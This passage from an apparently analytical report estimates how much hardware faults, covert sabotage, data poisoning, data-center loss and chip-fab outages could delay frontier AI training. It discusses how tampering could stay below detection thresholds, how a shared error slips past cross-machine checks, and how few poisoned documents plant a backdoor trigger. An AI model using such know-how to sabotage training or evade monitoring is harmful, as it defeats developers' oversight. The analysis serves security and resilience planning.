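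That improvement may not last at larger scales. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives the 93 percent for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained across several data centers, and 97 percent for Gemini 1.0, which it trained at a smaller scale. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. If the whole job takes 10 minutes to restart each time, only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent, remain for training.

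Their remedy is to divide the chips into 12 groups of about 8,000, each with a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group drops out for repairs, and the other 11 continue after a short pause. With a three-minute pause, the run progresses at (8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18, or 80 percent, of full speed. The three-minute figure seems to allow for two fixes that the team had not yet retested at full scale. In the one short test on 98,000 GPUs, the run stalled for about three minutes when a group failed and another 100 seconds when it rejoined, which would lower progress to 72 percent of full speed. Google uses a similar method. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that a hardware failure delays the run by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more, and that the run continues at about 97 percent of its normal speed while the failed part recovers.

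The 18-minute figure is uncertain. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, a run on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted only about every 50 minutes. Either servers fail more often in a larger run or the two figures count different things. ByteDance's numbers have a similar problem. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the Chinese company kept a system of 9,600 GPUs training for 97 percent of the time over three months and detected 38,236 explicit failures, about 420 a day. If each had stopped the job, the average stop could have lasted only six seconds, so most of them probably never stopped it.

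The largest runs have the least room for extra failures. If a saboteur doubled the failure rate at 100,000 GPUs, a failure would occur every 9 minutes, and a job that needs 10 minutes to restart would make no progress. A run divided into 12 groups would fall from 80 percent of full speed to about 60. But the saboteur would have to cause 80 extra failures a day, and a monitoring tool would trace most of them to particular servers. The company could then stop using those servers, go back to a smaller run or move the work to another site.

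Unusual kinds of failure would also attract attention. Cooling caused only 2 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's log of its 32,000-GPU run, so even a few cooling failures would look odd.

### Chips that compute wrongly

Some faulty chips return wrong numbers with no error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. The run continues and saves the damage in its checkpoints, so restarting from the latest one may not help.

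These errors are rare on any one chip but common in a large cluster. *Gemini* reported that Google expected them to affect training every week or two. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. That is about one every eight days for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, consistent with Google's estimate. Only three of the 18 caused a visible training failure.

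Numerical errors take much longer to resolve than crashes do. In Meta's 32,000-GPU run, they caused 37 interruptions. Staff traced all of them to seven machines, after investigations that lasted from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring numbers in a model with two trillion of them had suddenly become enormous.

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 faulty GPUs at ByteDance, explains why faulty chips take so long to find. Engineers tend to suspect their own software first, and they can spend days or weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist. Standard hardware tests missed more than 60 percent of the faulty chips, because many chips go wrong only on particular calculations with particular inputs. In one case engineers restarted training ten times from the same checkpoint, and the error measure jumped in only some of the runs, at different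 points. A software bug would normally have appeared at the same point every time, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware.

The main method of detection is to repeat the calculation on different machines. Engineers first make training deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same output, down to the last bit. They then rerun the suspicious steps on two groups of machines and look for the first place where the results differ. Zheng and colleagues found that deterministic training was less than 0.01 percent slower. Their automated system let training resume within an hour of isolating the faulty group. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes removing a group of eight machines when only one or two are likely to be faulty, because identifying the faulty ones would take longer.

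A second method checks the arithmetic during training. Most of the work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. If C = A × B, and **1** is a column of ones, then

C × **1** = A × (B × **1**)

The left side adds up each row of the answer. The right side reaches the same totals separately, with much less computation, so a mismatch indicates an error. Rounding also causes small mismatches, so Lei and colleagues' system first marks the calculation as suspicious, then runs an exact repeat when the chip is idle. The checks slowed training by 0.86 percent. The system caught all eight machines with known faults, while the chip vendor's own tests caught two. ByteDance found 13 of its 18 incidents in the first half of the period and the other five in the second, after it had removed the bad chips. Other methods found a faulty GPU that the system had missed, and Lei and colleagues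 accept that there may be others.

A third approach is to watch for signs of harmful errors, such as sudden jumps in the gradient, and repeat the latest step whenever they appear. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that this limited the damage, but the largest model tested had 1.3 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards.

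Finding a faulty chip can take far more computing than repeating the work it spoils. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault that appears in one step out of 10,000 forces the company to repeat about 1.5 percent of a training run. Finding the chip by the older method of repeated reruns would use as much computing as nearly three whole runs. Few companies would accept that, which is partly why the newer methods exist.

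### Stealth against effect

All of these checks were built to catch accidents. Repeating a calculation on another machine exposes a chip that gives a different result, but would not expose an error that every machine shared. Fast16, the 2005 malware, apparently spread through a facility so that its machines would all make the same error. To catch a shared error, a company would have to rely on tests of the model itself, which it runs throughout training anyway. Meta caught some of its silent errors that way.

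If a saboteur does obvious damage, the company goes back to the last good checkpoint. The run loses the time since the damage began plus the time needed to find the cause, which is minutes for a crash and hours or days for most silent errors. In the worst case, damage begins early and becomes obvious only at the end, and the company could lose an entire run of perhaps 90 days. Frequent tests and old checkpoints make this less likely. The K2 team kept 360 checkpoints, so it could have gone back to almost any point in its run. This defense is weakest for abilities that developers can test only after later training.

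A saboteur who wants to go unnoticed has to keep the damage within what the company would accept as normal. If the tampering wastes a share p of the computing in a run of T days, the company loses p × T days of work. The speed of the Llama 3 run varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, because the chips slowed down in the midday heat. Over a 90-day run, a hidden loss of 2 percent would waste 1.8 days of work. Wasting four weeks would require a loss of 31 percent.

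How much delay a saboteur can cause unnoticed depends on how big a shortfall a company would put down to bad luck. Random variation averages out over a long run, which makes a steady loss easier to see as the weeks pass, but uncertainty about how good the model should have been remains. Developers usually tune their methods on small models and apply them directly to the large one, as Salpekar and colleagues did, and the result can surprise them. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on this uncertainty when they argue that a disappointing model is weak evidence of an attack. If a company would accept a shortfall of 10 percent without investigating, the saboteur can delay the project by up to nine days, or 4.5 if only half of the project's progress depends on that run. No company has published how large a shortfall it would accept.

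Experiments with small errors suggest that training tolerates them well. Zheng and colleagues altered a tenth of the values in a model's calculations by 1 percent and by 10 percent. The error measure differed little at first from that of an untouched run, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. They present this as a problem for detection, but it may also mean that training was correcting much of the damage. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that faulty machines produced models whose weights drifted away from the correct ones while the error measure stayed about the same. Those models may not be worse, since many sets of weights can perform equally well. Neither experiment establishes that a hidden error can make a large model much weaker, and most of the errors known to have done harm caused visible jumps in the error measure.

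This fits the trade-off between speed, intensity and control that Lennart Maschmeyer describes in cyber operations. Engineers notice stronger tampering sooner, while weaker tampering needs most of the run to add up. In that time engineers change the code and replace machines, so the saboteur may lose control of the effect. Speed matters more here than it did at Natanz, because a training run ends after weeks or months. Jason Healey's reply, that repeated operations may add up, applies better to a company that starts a new run every few months and never finds out why the last one fell short.

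### Poisoned training data

One recent finding seems to contradict the claim that small interference has small effects. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether a few malicious documents in the training data could give a model a backdoor, meaning a behavior that appears only after a trigger phrase. The researchers pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. These documents taught a model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

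A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. Researchers had previously mostly assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. If the number needed is nearly constant, poisoning gets easier as the data grows, because there are more places to put the same 250 documents.

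Planting a backdoor is different from weakening a model, though. The method is meant to leave ordinary performance intact so that nobody notices the backdoor, and in the team's fine-tuning experiments the poisoned models did about as well on standard tests as clean ones. A small number of poisoned documents is probably enough because the trigger phrase is so rare in clean text that almost no clean documents counteract them. General ability comes from patterns repeated across billions of clean documents, and a saboteur would have to outweigh those documents to weaken it.

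If poisoned text only wastes the computing spent on it, then poisoning 0.00016 percent of the data for a 90-day run would waste about 12 seconds. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an outsider could alter up to 0.27 percent of one widely used dataset, which would waste about six hours. Bad data might do more harm, for example by teaching the model false patterns that good data then has to correct. Souly and colleagues did not test this, and their result gives no reason to think that 250 documents would be enough.

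A backdoor also may not survive until a model's release. In a second experiment, the team taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. The team did not test whether backdoors survive all the later training that a commercial model goes through. A backdoor could still cause delay if the company found it and no longer trusted the model, but the delay would come from the company's own search and repairs rather than from any loss of ability in the model.

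### Smaller runs after pretraining

Much of a model's ability now comes from the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, and some of these runs use far fewer chips. Smaller runs crash less often. *TrainMover* (2024) cites figures from Meta that put the average time between failures at 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3, which used 16 times as many. The smaller job failed only about a third as often, but each crash left a sixteenth as many chips idle.

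Reinforcement learning also holds up better because its attempts come from separate copies of the model, so if one copy fails, the others can continue. A short run is also easy to repeat. If a company finds that a two-week run has gone wrong, it loses at most those two weeks and the time spent discovering the problem, and can restart from the same pretrained model. Damage to the pretrained model is worse because every later run that starts from it inherits the damage.

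Smaller runs may be more exposed in other ways. They use much less data, so each example counts for more. When Souly and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning of an existing model, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. In reinforcement learning, wrong scores would teach the model the wrong lesson from every attempt. Tests would soon reveal a large scoring error, but developers could mistake a small one for the kind of design flaw they often have to correct anyway.

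The delay also depends on when the attack happens. Post-training is one of the last steps before a model is ready. If the rest of the project is waiting for it, losing a week of post-training delays the project by nearly a week, unless the company can repeat the run faster by using more chips. This is easier for post-training than for pretraining, because repeating the run takes only a few thousand spare GPUs rather than tens of thousands.

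Smaller runs are also harder to find. Barnett and Scher think that rivals can probably see and sabotage AI projects fairly easily today, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. If more progress comes from many short runs on a few thousand chips each, a saboteur would have to find the right run and act within days, and could expect to delay the company by about the length of one run.

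## Concentrated campuses and dispersed compute as targets

A training run recovers from a broken chip in minutes, but losing a whole site can stop work there for months. The delay to the company depends on what share of its compute the site held and how quickly other sites can take over the work.

### Where the compute is

Epoch AI estimates the size of large AI data centers from satellite images, building permits and company statements. It counts buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one site if they share an owner or operator. In November 2026 it covered 99 sites, whose computing equipment could draw 15.7 gigawatts in total. The five largest made up 28 percent of that. The table gives their compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100 chip from 2022.

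| Campus | Users | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

The ranking changes quickly. Earlier the same month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. The estimates are also rough, and about a fifth are off by more than a factor of 1.4. The growth trend is clearer than the ranking. Epoch AI estimates that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

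A campus this large may be running many separate jobs, so its size is a poor guide to how much a company would lose if it lost the campus. The loss also depends on the company's total compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates those totals for December 2025. The shares below are the compute at each company's largest site at about that date, divided by the company's estimated total.

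| Company | Total, H100-equivalents | Largest site | Share at that site |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 280,000 | About 45% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 470,000 | About 40% |
| Meta's AI lab | 996,000 | 170,000–410,000 | 17–41% |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 250,000–370,000 | 14–21% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 210,000 | At most 13% |

The range for Meta is wide because it was still installing chips at Prometheus around the turn of the year. OpenAI's upper figure assumes that it used all of Fairwater Atlanta, which it shares with Microsoft. The totals are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Anthropic's total would put Anthropic's share between 27 and 56 percent.

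SpaceXAI had about 45 percent of its compute at each of two sites in Memphis, so a storm or a regional power failure could have affected about 90 percent of it. At the other extreme, Google DeepMind would have lost about an eighth of its compute if Google's largest site had been lost.

Anthropic's share has probably not risen since. Epoch AI lists five campuses that Anthropic uses, besides part of Colossus 2. By Epoch AI's estimates and projections for autumn 2026, New Carlisle has about 40 percent of their combined compute. Including the chips that Anthropic rents elsewhere would lower that figure.

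### Compute that could change jobs

A company that loses a site can move chips over from other work. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI, and most of the research half went to work other than the big training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the runs that produced OpenAI's released models took about 10 percent of its research compute spending in 2024. The figures for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12 and 23 percent.

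If the 10 percent share still held in 2025, OpenAI's final training runs used only about 5 percent of its total compute. Almost any of its large sites would then have enough chips to take over a run that lost its original site. Taking chips from experiments would still slow the project, because researchers use experiments to decide what to train next. The chips that serve users are closer to spare capacity, but moving them would lose revenue and annoy customers.

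A developer can't move all the chips that run its models to pretraining. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and the developer may lack operational control over those chips, as Epoch AI points out. Chips set up to serve users may also lack the fast connections that pretraining needs.

Companies can also rent compute from each other. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes the deal and estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at that point,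 so a government trying to rescue a damaged project could find most of the chips at five companies. But the market was already tight, with the hourly price of a GPU up by about 30 percent in 2026, and any chips moved to the project would be taken from other work.

### Training one model at several sites

A run that uses several sites at once can lose one of them and continue. The difficulty is communication. In the simplest method each site holds a full copy of the model and works through its own share of the text. At every step the sites combine their gradients, so that all the copies change in the same way. Each exchange takes roughly

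exchange time ≈ signal delay + (size of the gradients ÷ bandwidth)

Latency, or signal delay, grows with distance, but light in optical fiber covers a kilometer in about 5 microseconds, so even 4,800 kilometers adds only 24 milliseconds. Bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second, is the harder limit because a gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. An ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second could exchange gradients within a second only for models of up to about 560 million weights, a tiny fraction of the size of today's largest.

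Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyzes a much bigger case, a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 American sites. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion weights, and each training step takes about 5 seconds. At 16 bits per number, the gradients total 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). A dedicated network carrying 6 petabits a second would move them in 0.19 seconds, or 0.22 with the signal delay. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would be less than 5 percent slower. The network would have 30 times the capacity of one of the largest transatlantic cables, but its cost of about $410 million would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers.

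The other approach is to exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy for a fixed number of steps, H, and then reports only how far its weights have moved. The system averages those movements and treats the result as if it were a gradient:

new shared weights = old shared weights − (step size × average of [old shared weights − each site's weights])

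If H is 100, the sites send about a hundredth as much data. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which could make the model worse, so the published tests compare its quality with that of a model trained the ordinary way.

DiLoCo still made every site wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a system that avoids this wait by combining updates as soon as a minimum number of groups of chips have sent theirs. A group that drops out collects the missed updates when it returns. The Google team simulated failures on up to 2.4 million chips, assuming that each chip fails once a year. At the largest scale, a single group did useful work 40 percent of the time, four groups 73 percent and 16 groups 86 percent. With four groups, at least part of the system was training 99 percent of the time.

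The simulation covers chips that fail and soon come back, which is a milder problem than a site that stays offline for months. The experiments behind it used thousands of chips, not millions. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the team also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and matched the quality of training in one data center. Exchanging 12 billion 16-bit numbers over such a link takes between 38 and 96 seconds, so doing it at every training step would have been far too slow.

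Companies have used several sites to train much larger models, but over faster links. Google did so for the first Gemini and for Gemini 2.5, according to statements Lockwood collects. Nvidia has trained a model of 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, and claims 96 percent efficiency for training across separate sites. Microsoft has connected its Wisconsin and Atlanta campuses, roughly 700 miles apart, with a fiber network. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager says the sites support a single training job. These are the companies' own accounts of products they sell, and none reports what happened when a large run lost a distant site.

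Epoch AI expects developers to prefer single large campuses for as long as they can get enough power for them, because spreading a training run across sites adds network links that can fail and requires more engineering. If the sites train synchronously, a problem at any one of them interrupts all of them until the system reconfigures. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread because copies of the model work separately.

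### Losing one site of four

Suppose that a company has four equal sites. Each uses half of its chips for one shared training run and the other half to serve users. The run should take 100 days, and on day 40 one site goes down and stays down. The remaining work would have taken four sites 60 days, so it takes three sites 80. In general, if R days remain and the run uses N equal sites, losing one delays the run by

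R ÷ (N − 1)

which is 20 days here. With ten sites it would be less than seven.

The company can shorten the delay by moving chips from its users to the run.

| Response | Delay to the run | Capacity left for users |
|---|---|---|
| Move nothing | 20 days | 75% |
| Replace half of the lost training compute | 9 days | 63% |
| Replace all of it | Only the time needed to switch | 50% |

Halving its service would be drastic for a company that depends on subscription revenue, but the company might accept that for two months if it believed it was close to a decisive advance.

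If the whole run had been at the lost site, it would have stopped completely until the site was repaired or the company moved the run elsewhere. Moving it requires a recent checkpoint at another site, which is easy to arrange. The weights of a 2-trillion-parameter model take up about 4 terabytes at 16 bits each, and a fast link can copy a full checkpoint, which is a few times larger, in well under an hour. The constraint is having enough connected chips to continue the run.

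After the run, the company still has only three sites, but it is building new ones. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. If a company growing at that pace lost a quarter of its compute but still opened its new sites on schedule, it would have 4^t − 0.25 times its original total after t years, and would regain that total in about eight weeks (t = 0.16). Compared with what it would have had without the loss, its compute would be 25 percent lower at first, about 12 percent lower after six months and 6 percent lower after a year. If progress is proportional to compute and the company reassigns nothing, those shortfalls add up to a delay of about nine weeks, even if the lost site never reopens. A company whose compute was not growing would lose 13 weeks for every year that the site stayed shut.

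The nine-week estimate is probably too high, because progress also depends on people and ideas that would survive the loss of a building. It could be too low if the lost chips were about to be used for the next big run.

### The Gulf data centers and three fires

The best evidence on how long a damaged site stays down comes from the Iranian drone strikes of March 2026 on Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon said the strikes caused structural damage and interrupted power, and that water used to put out fires caused further damage in some places (Fortune 2026). Around 60 of Amazon's cloud services in the region were down at first, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, and banking and payments were among the services affected (Kahn 2026).

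Nearby data centers normally take over when one fails, but this protection failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). At the end of April, two months after the first strikes, 37 services in the Emirates were still disrupted (Khaleej Times, 2026, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*). Amazon expected repairs in both countries to take several months and told customers to use remote backups to restore whatever they could not reach (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*).

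The sites were still offline in mid-September, so T in the net-delay formula was at least 28 weeks, which includes the effects of a war. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that Iran hit the sites more than once. A company has little reason to hurry repairs that another drone might undo. The same damage might take less time to fix in a country at peace.

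If an AI company lost a site with 40 percent of its compute for 28 weeks and replaced none of it, the direct delay would be about 11 weeks, ignoring growth. If it replaced 60 percent of the lost work, the delay would be about four and a half weeks. If the site held a quarter of the compute instead, the delay with the same replacement would be just under three weeks.

Accidental fires have usually caused shorter outages. In March 2021 a fire at the French company OVHcloud's site in Strasbourg destroyed one data center and damaged the one next to it. The company restarted the undamaged buildings over the following weeks, but some customers permanently lost data because their backups were on the same site. In October 2022 a battery fire at a data center near Seoul shut down KakaoTalk, a messaging service most South Koreans use, and full service took more than five days to return. The building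 was repairable, but Kakao had not duplicated enough of its systems elsewhere. Another battery fire, at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon in September 2025, took down about 700 public systems and destroyed a shared drive that had no backup. Officials needed about three months to restore the systems.

In all of these cases, the length of the outage depended as much on what the operator had kept elsewhere as on the fire. An AI developer that copies its checkpoints to another site is better placed to recover than the officials in Daejeon were, but it needs far more computing power to resume work than a messaging service does.

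### How long rebuilding takes

The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Filling a finished building with chips is much faster. By Epoch AI's count, Prometheus went from no working compute in September 2025 to about 410,000 H100-equivalents four months later.

Power is often the slowest part. American utilities take over 55 months to process grid connection requests of 200 megawatts or more. A damaged campus avoids that wait unless it has to move, but replacing its electrical equipment could take years. Buyers of large power transformers in the United States were waiting two to three years in 2025, and makers of big gas turbines had orders stretching several years ahead. Developers have worked around such shortages before. The first stages of Colossus ran on hundreds of megawatts of off-grid generation, and a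 company in a hurry could buy equipment intended for another site.

A rebuild could therefore take a few months if the building and its power supply survive, and two years or more if they don't. The replacement chips would also have to come from fabs that already have long queues. If a company with a lead of about seven months loses a campus outright, the race will probably be decided before the campus reopens.

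### Fixed sites against movable work

Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* makes the case that data centers are vulnerable, drawing on a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory. Frontier data centers have known addresses and draw hundreds of megawatts, so a rival can find and measure them. They also concentrate equipment that is hard to house elsewhere. A rack of AI chips can consume up to 250 kilowatts, and above 100 it needs liquid cooling, which older data centers can't provide without rebuilding. A company whose chips survived a disaster might therefore have nowhere to run them. The model maps ways one country could reduce another's compute, but it is qualitative and doesn't estimate how long any of them would delay a project.

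Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique of the MAIM proposal, that AI projects can be resilient to sabotage. They contrast nuclear retaliation, which is almost certain to do terrible damage, with the destruction of a data center, whose owner can rebuild it or move the training elsewhere. Distributed training makes any one building matter less, and a determined government could put its compute underground.

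Of their two main points, the one about moving the work has held up better than the one about rebuilding. Past rebuilding times offer little reassurance to a company with a lead of a few months. Moving the work to other sites looks more realistic than it did when they wrote, now that Google has published a training method that tolerates missing sites and Microsoft has linked its campuses.

A commenter on the essay defends MAIM, arguing that states can cripple any project that needs a vast concentration of compute, which the commenter thinks describes all current large-scale development. But the commenter adds that if compute becomes less centralized, states should work to preserve this vulnerability and might agree to keep compute centralized. So both sides accept that dispersal would weaken sabotage. They disagree about how dispersed compute already is, which varies by company. SpaceXAI,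 with nearly everything in one city in late 2025, fits the commenter's description, while Google DeepMind is closer to Wildeford and Delaney's.

### Which losses could stay covert

Nobody could hide the destruction of a campus. Satellites photograph these sites regularly, and customers and investors would notice the missing compute within hours. A saboteur could only hope to hide the cause, by making one fire look like an accident. If a large AI site had a serious accidental fire every 50 years on average, which is an assumed figure, the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers would have about two a year, so one more would not prove sabotage. But in any given year, the chance that a given company's two largest sites would both burn by accident in the same calendar month would be about 1 in 30,000. A second fire would therefore look like an attack, and a company with many sites could absorb the first.

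Smaller losses are easier to pass off as ordinary failures. The table below assumes that a company has 40 percent of its compute at its largest campus and that its progress is proportional to its compute. Where the table gives two figures, the second assumes that the company replaces 60 percent of the lost work.

| Loss | Could it pass for bad luck? | Direct delay |
|---|---|---|
| Largest campus down for three days | Yes | About 1 day |
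| Largest campus 5% slower for a year | Perhaps | 7 days |
| Fire closes a quarter of that campus for six months | Once | 18 days, or 7 |
| New campus, a quarter of planned compute, opens three months late | Yes | 23 days, or 9 |
| Largest campus shut for 28 weeks | No | 11 weeks, or 4.5 |

The hidden slowdown is less promising than it looks because the operator would probably notice it. Companies such as Meta collect data from every chip several times a minute. Large AI data centers typically draw only 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance, so an outsider would not notice a 5 percent drop.

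A late opening is the most useful deniable loss for a saboteur. Big construction projects often run late because of permits, weather or local opposition, so a three-month delay needs no special explanation. Help Net Security notes that a foreign government can amplify public hostility to data centers without touching the site. A company that blames the planning process won't add security measures that slow its work, so the only delay comes from the missing compute. The company can also rent some of that compute, as Anthropic did in 2026 when demand for its models grew faster than its own capacity.

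## What chip factory outages show about delaying AI

A company whose new campus opens late can rent chips, but renting doesn't help much if the fabs have stopped making them. Accidents have stopped fabs many times, and these outages are better documented than sabotage because the owners usually had to tell investors how long recovery took and what it cost. As with faults in training runs, a saboteur could choose a more damaging time and place than chance did. But an earthquake shakes every machine in a fab at once, which is more than a saboteur who wants to stay hidden could do.

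### Why a stoppage of days costs weeks

A fab makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon that hold many chips each. Machines build up the circuits layer by layer, in hundreds of steps. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC resumes chip production following biggest earthquake in 25 years*, an advanced chip can take months to get through. Chipmakers keep the exact time secret, but outsiders usually assume about 100 days for the most advanced chips. So at any moment a fab holds about 100 days' worth of unfinished wafers, and a sudden stop can spoil wafers at every stage. Roughly,

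output lost, in days ≈ D + s × C

Here D is the output lost while machines are stopped or running slowly, s is the share of unfinished wafers that engineers have to scrap, and C is the time a wafer takes to pass through the fab. If a wafer takes 100 days, a three-day stoppage that spoils 10 percent of the unfinished wafers reduces output by 3 + 10 = 13 days' worth. The formula assumes that the fab has no spare capacity for catching up, since most fabs already run day and night.

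Figures from the Taiwan earthquake of September 1999 fit the formula fairly well. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which now makes nearly all the leading AI chips, got its full power supply back on the fifth day. Semiconductor Digest reports that output was at 20 percent that day and 90 percent on the eighth. If output was zero before then and rose steadily afterward, TSMC lost about six days. The bank Merrill Lynch, quoted by Computerworld (1999), expected Taiwan's fabs to lose another half-week to a week of unfinished work. The total is nine to 13 days, close to the bank's own total of one and a half to two weeks.

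Restarting a fab is slow even when nothing breaks. NXP, a Dutch chipmaker with two fabs in Austin, Texas, normally takes about a week to idle a fab safely and another two weeks to restart it. In February 2021 a winter storm cut off its electricity, gas and water, forcing it to stop without the usual preparation. More staff could not return to the clean rooms for twelve days. They then had to test just under 1,000 machines in each fab for particles a thousandth as wide as a human hair. Pipes had burst in the cold, so workers cut through the roof and removed ruined air-handling units by crane. In mid-March, a month after the shutdown, NXP was still checking that the buildings were safe.

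### What the accidents cost

Early reports after an earthquake tend to focus on damaged machines, but the larger loss may be in the wafers. On the day of the February 2016 earthquake in southern Taiwan, TSMC (2016) estimated that it could restore more than 95 percent of its tools in two to three days. Eleven days later, TSMC (2016) said that deliveries from its worst-hit fab would be 10 to 50 days late and that about 100,000 large wafers would slip into the next quarter. Its fabs in Hsinchu and Taichung, the island's other two chipmaking centers, were unharmed.

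The stronger earthquake of April 2024 did less damage. More than 70 percent of the tools were running again within 10 hours, and all of them by the end of the third day, according to TSMC's *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024). The company expected to make up most of the lost output within the quarter. Memory makers in Taiwan also recovered quickly, but PC Gamer's *Taiwanese chipmaking bounces back after last week's 7.4 magnitude earthquake* mentions a report that one site of the American company Micron scrapped over 60 percent of its unfinished wafers. If the report is right and those wafers also took 100 days to make, the site lost about two months of output even though its machines were running again within days.

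A weaker earthquake in January 2025 cost TSMC more than the 2024 one, probably partly because of its location. SemiMedia's *TSMC reports up to 20,000 wafers may be scrapped due to earthquake* (2025) lists a main site for TSMC's 3-nanometer chips, then its most advanced, among the affected plants. TSMC still left its forecast for the year unchanged (TSMC, 2025). After another earthquake that December, the market research firm TrendForce found only minor losses, which chipmakers could cover from spare capacity and inventory (*Dec. 27 Taiwan Quake*, 2025).

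Two accidents at TSMC let us compare an obvious fault with a hidden one. In August 2018, a mistake during software installation on a new machine spread a computer virus through the company's network. TSMC recovered about 80 percent of the affected tools in two days and estimated the loss at about 3 percent of quarterly revenue, or just under three days' worth (TSMC 2018). In January 2019, TSMC found that a supplier had delivered a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that fabs use to print circuits, but only after wafers yielded fewer working chips than usual (TSMC 2019). It expected to lose about $550 million of revenue that quarter, or about 7.5 percent of what it would otherwise have earned. That is nearly a week's worth, more than twice the loss from the virus. In both cases, the company expected to make up the shipments in the following quarter.

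Contamination can also reach several sites at once. In early 2022, a tainted material disrupted two plants in different parts of Japan that Kioxia, a Japanese flash memory maker, shares with the American company Western Digital. Western Digital (2022) first estimated its loss at 6.5 exabytes of storage or more (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Blocks and Files' *Chemical contamination at Kioxia, Western Digital NAND fabs cleaned up* gives a later figure of about seven exabytes, and according to the same article, output would recover over the first half of the year. The plants returned to normal operation in late February, about a month after the contamination began, according to Evertiq's *Kioxia's production returns to normal after contamination* (2022). Armstrong (2022) cites an estimate that the loss was 13 percent of one quarter's flash memory but about 3 percent of the year's.

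Of the outages covered here, the slowest recoveries followed a power cut and a fire. The February 2021 storm also shut Samsung's fab in Austin. Power returned on February 20, but the plant was not close to normal until late March, according to KVUE's *Samsung's Austin semiconductor back in action after February freeze*. Recovery took this long even though Samsung had advance notice of the outage, which an executive quoted by SamMobile (2021) said had given the company time to prepare.

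In March 2021, a fire broke out at a plant owned by Renesas, a Japanese company that makes chips for cars. It burned only 11 machines, about 2 percent of those in the building, but also damaged the water and air systems. The upper floor escaped the fire but couldn't ship anything without the lower one (Renesas, *UPDATE 3*, 2021). Other factories could in principle have made about two-thirds of the products, but demand for chips was so high that many of those factories had no spare capacity. Production restarted after 29 days and reached its old level after 14 weeks. Renesas expected shipments to take about another four weeks to recover, because wafers started during the recovery still had to pass through the line (*UPDATE 10*, 2021).

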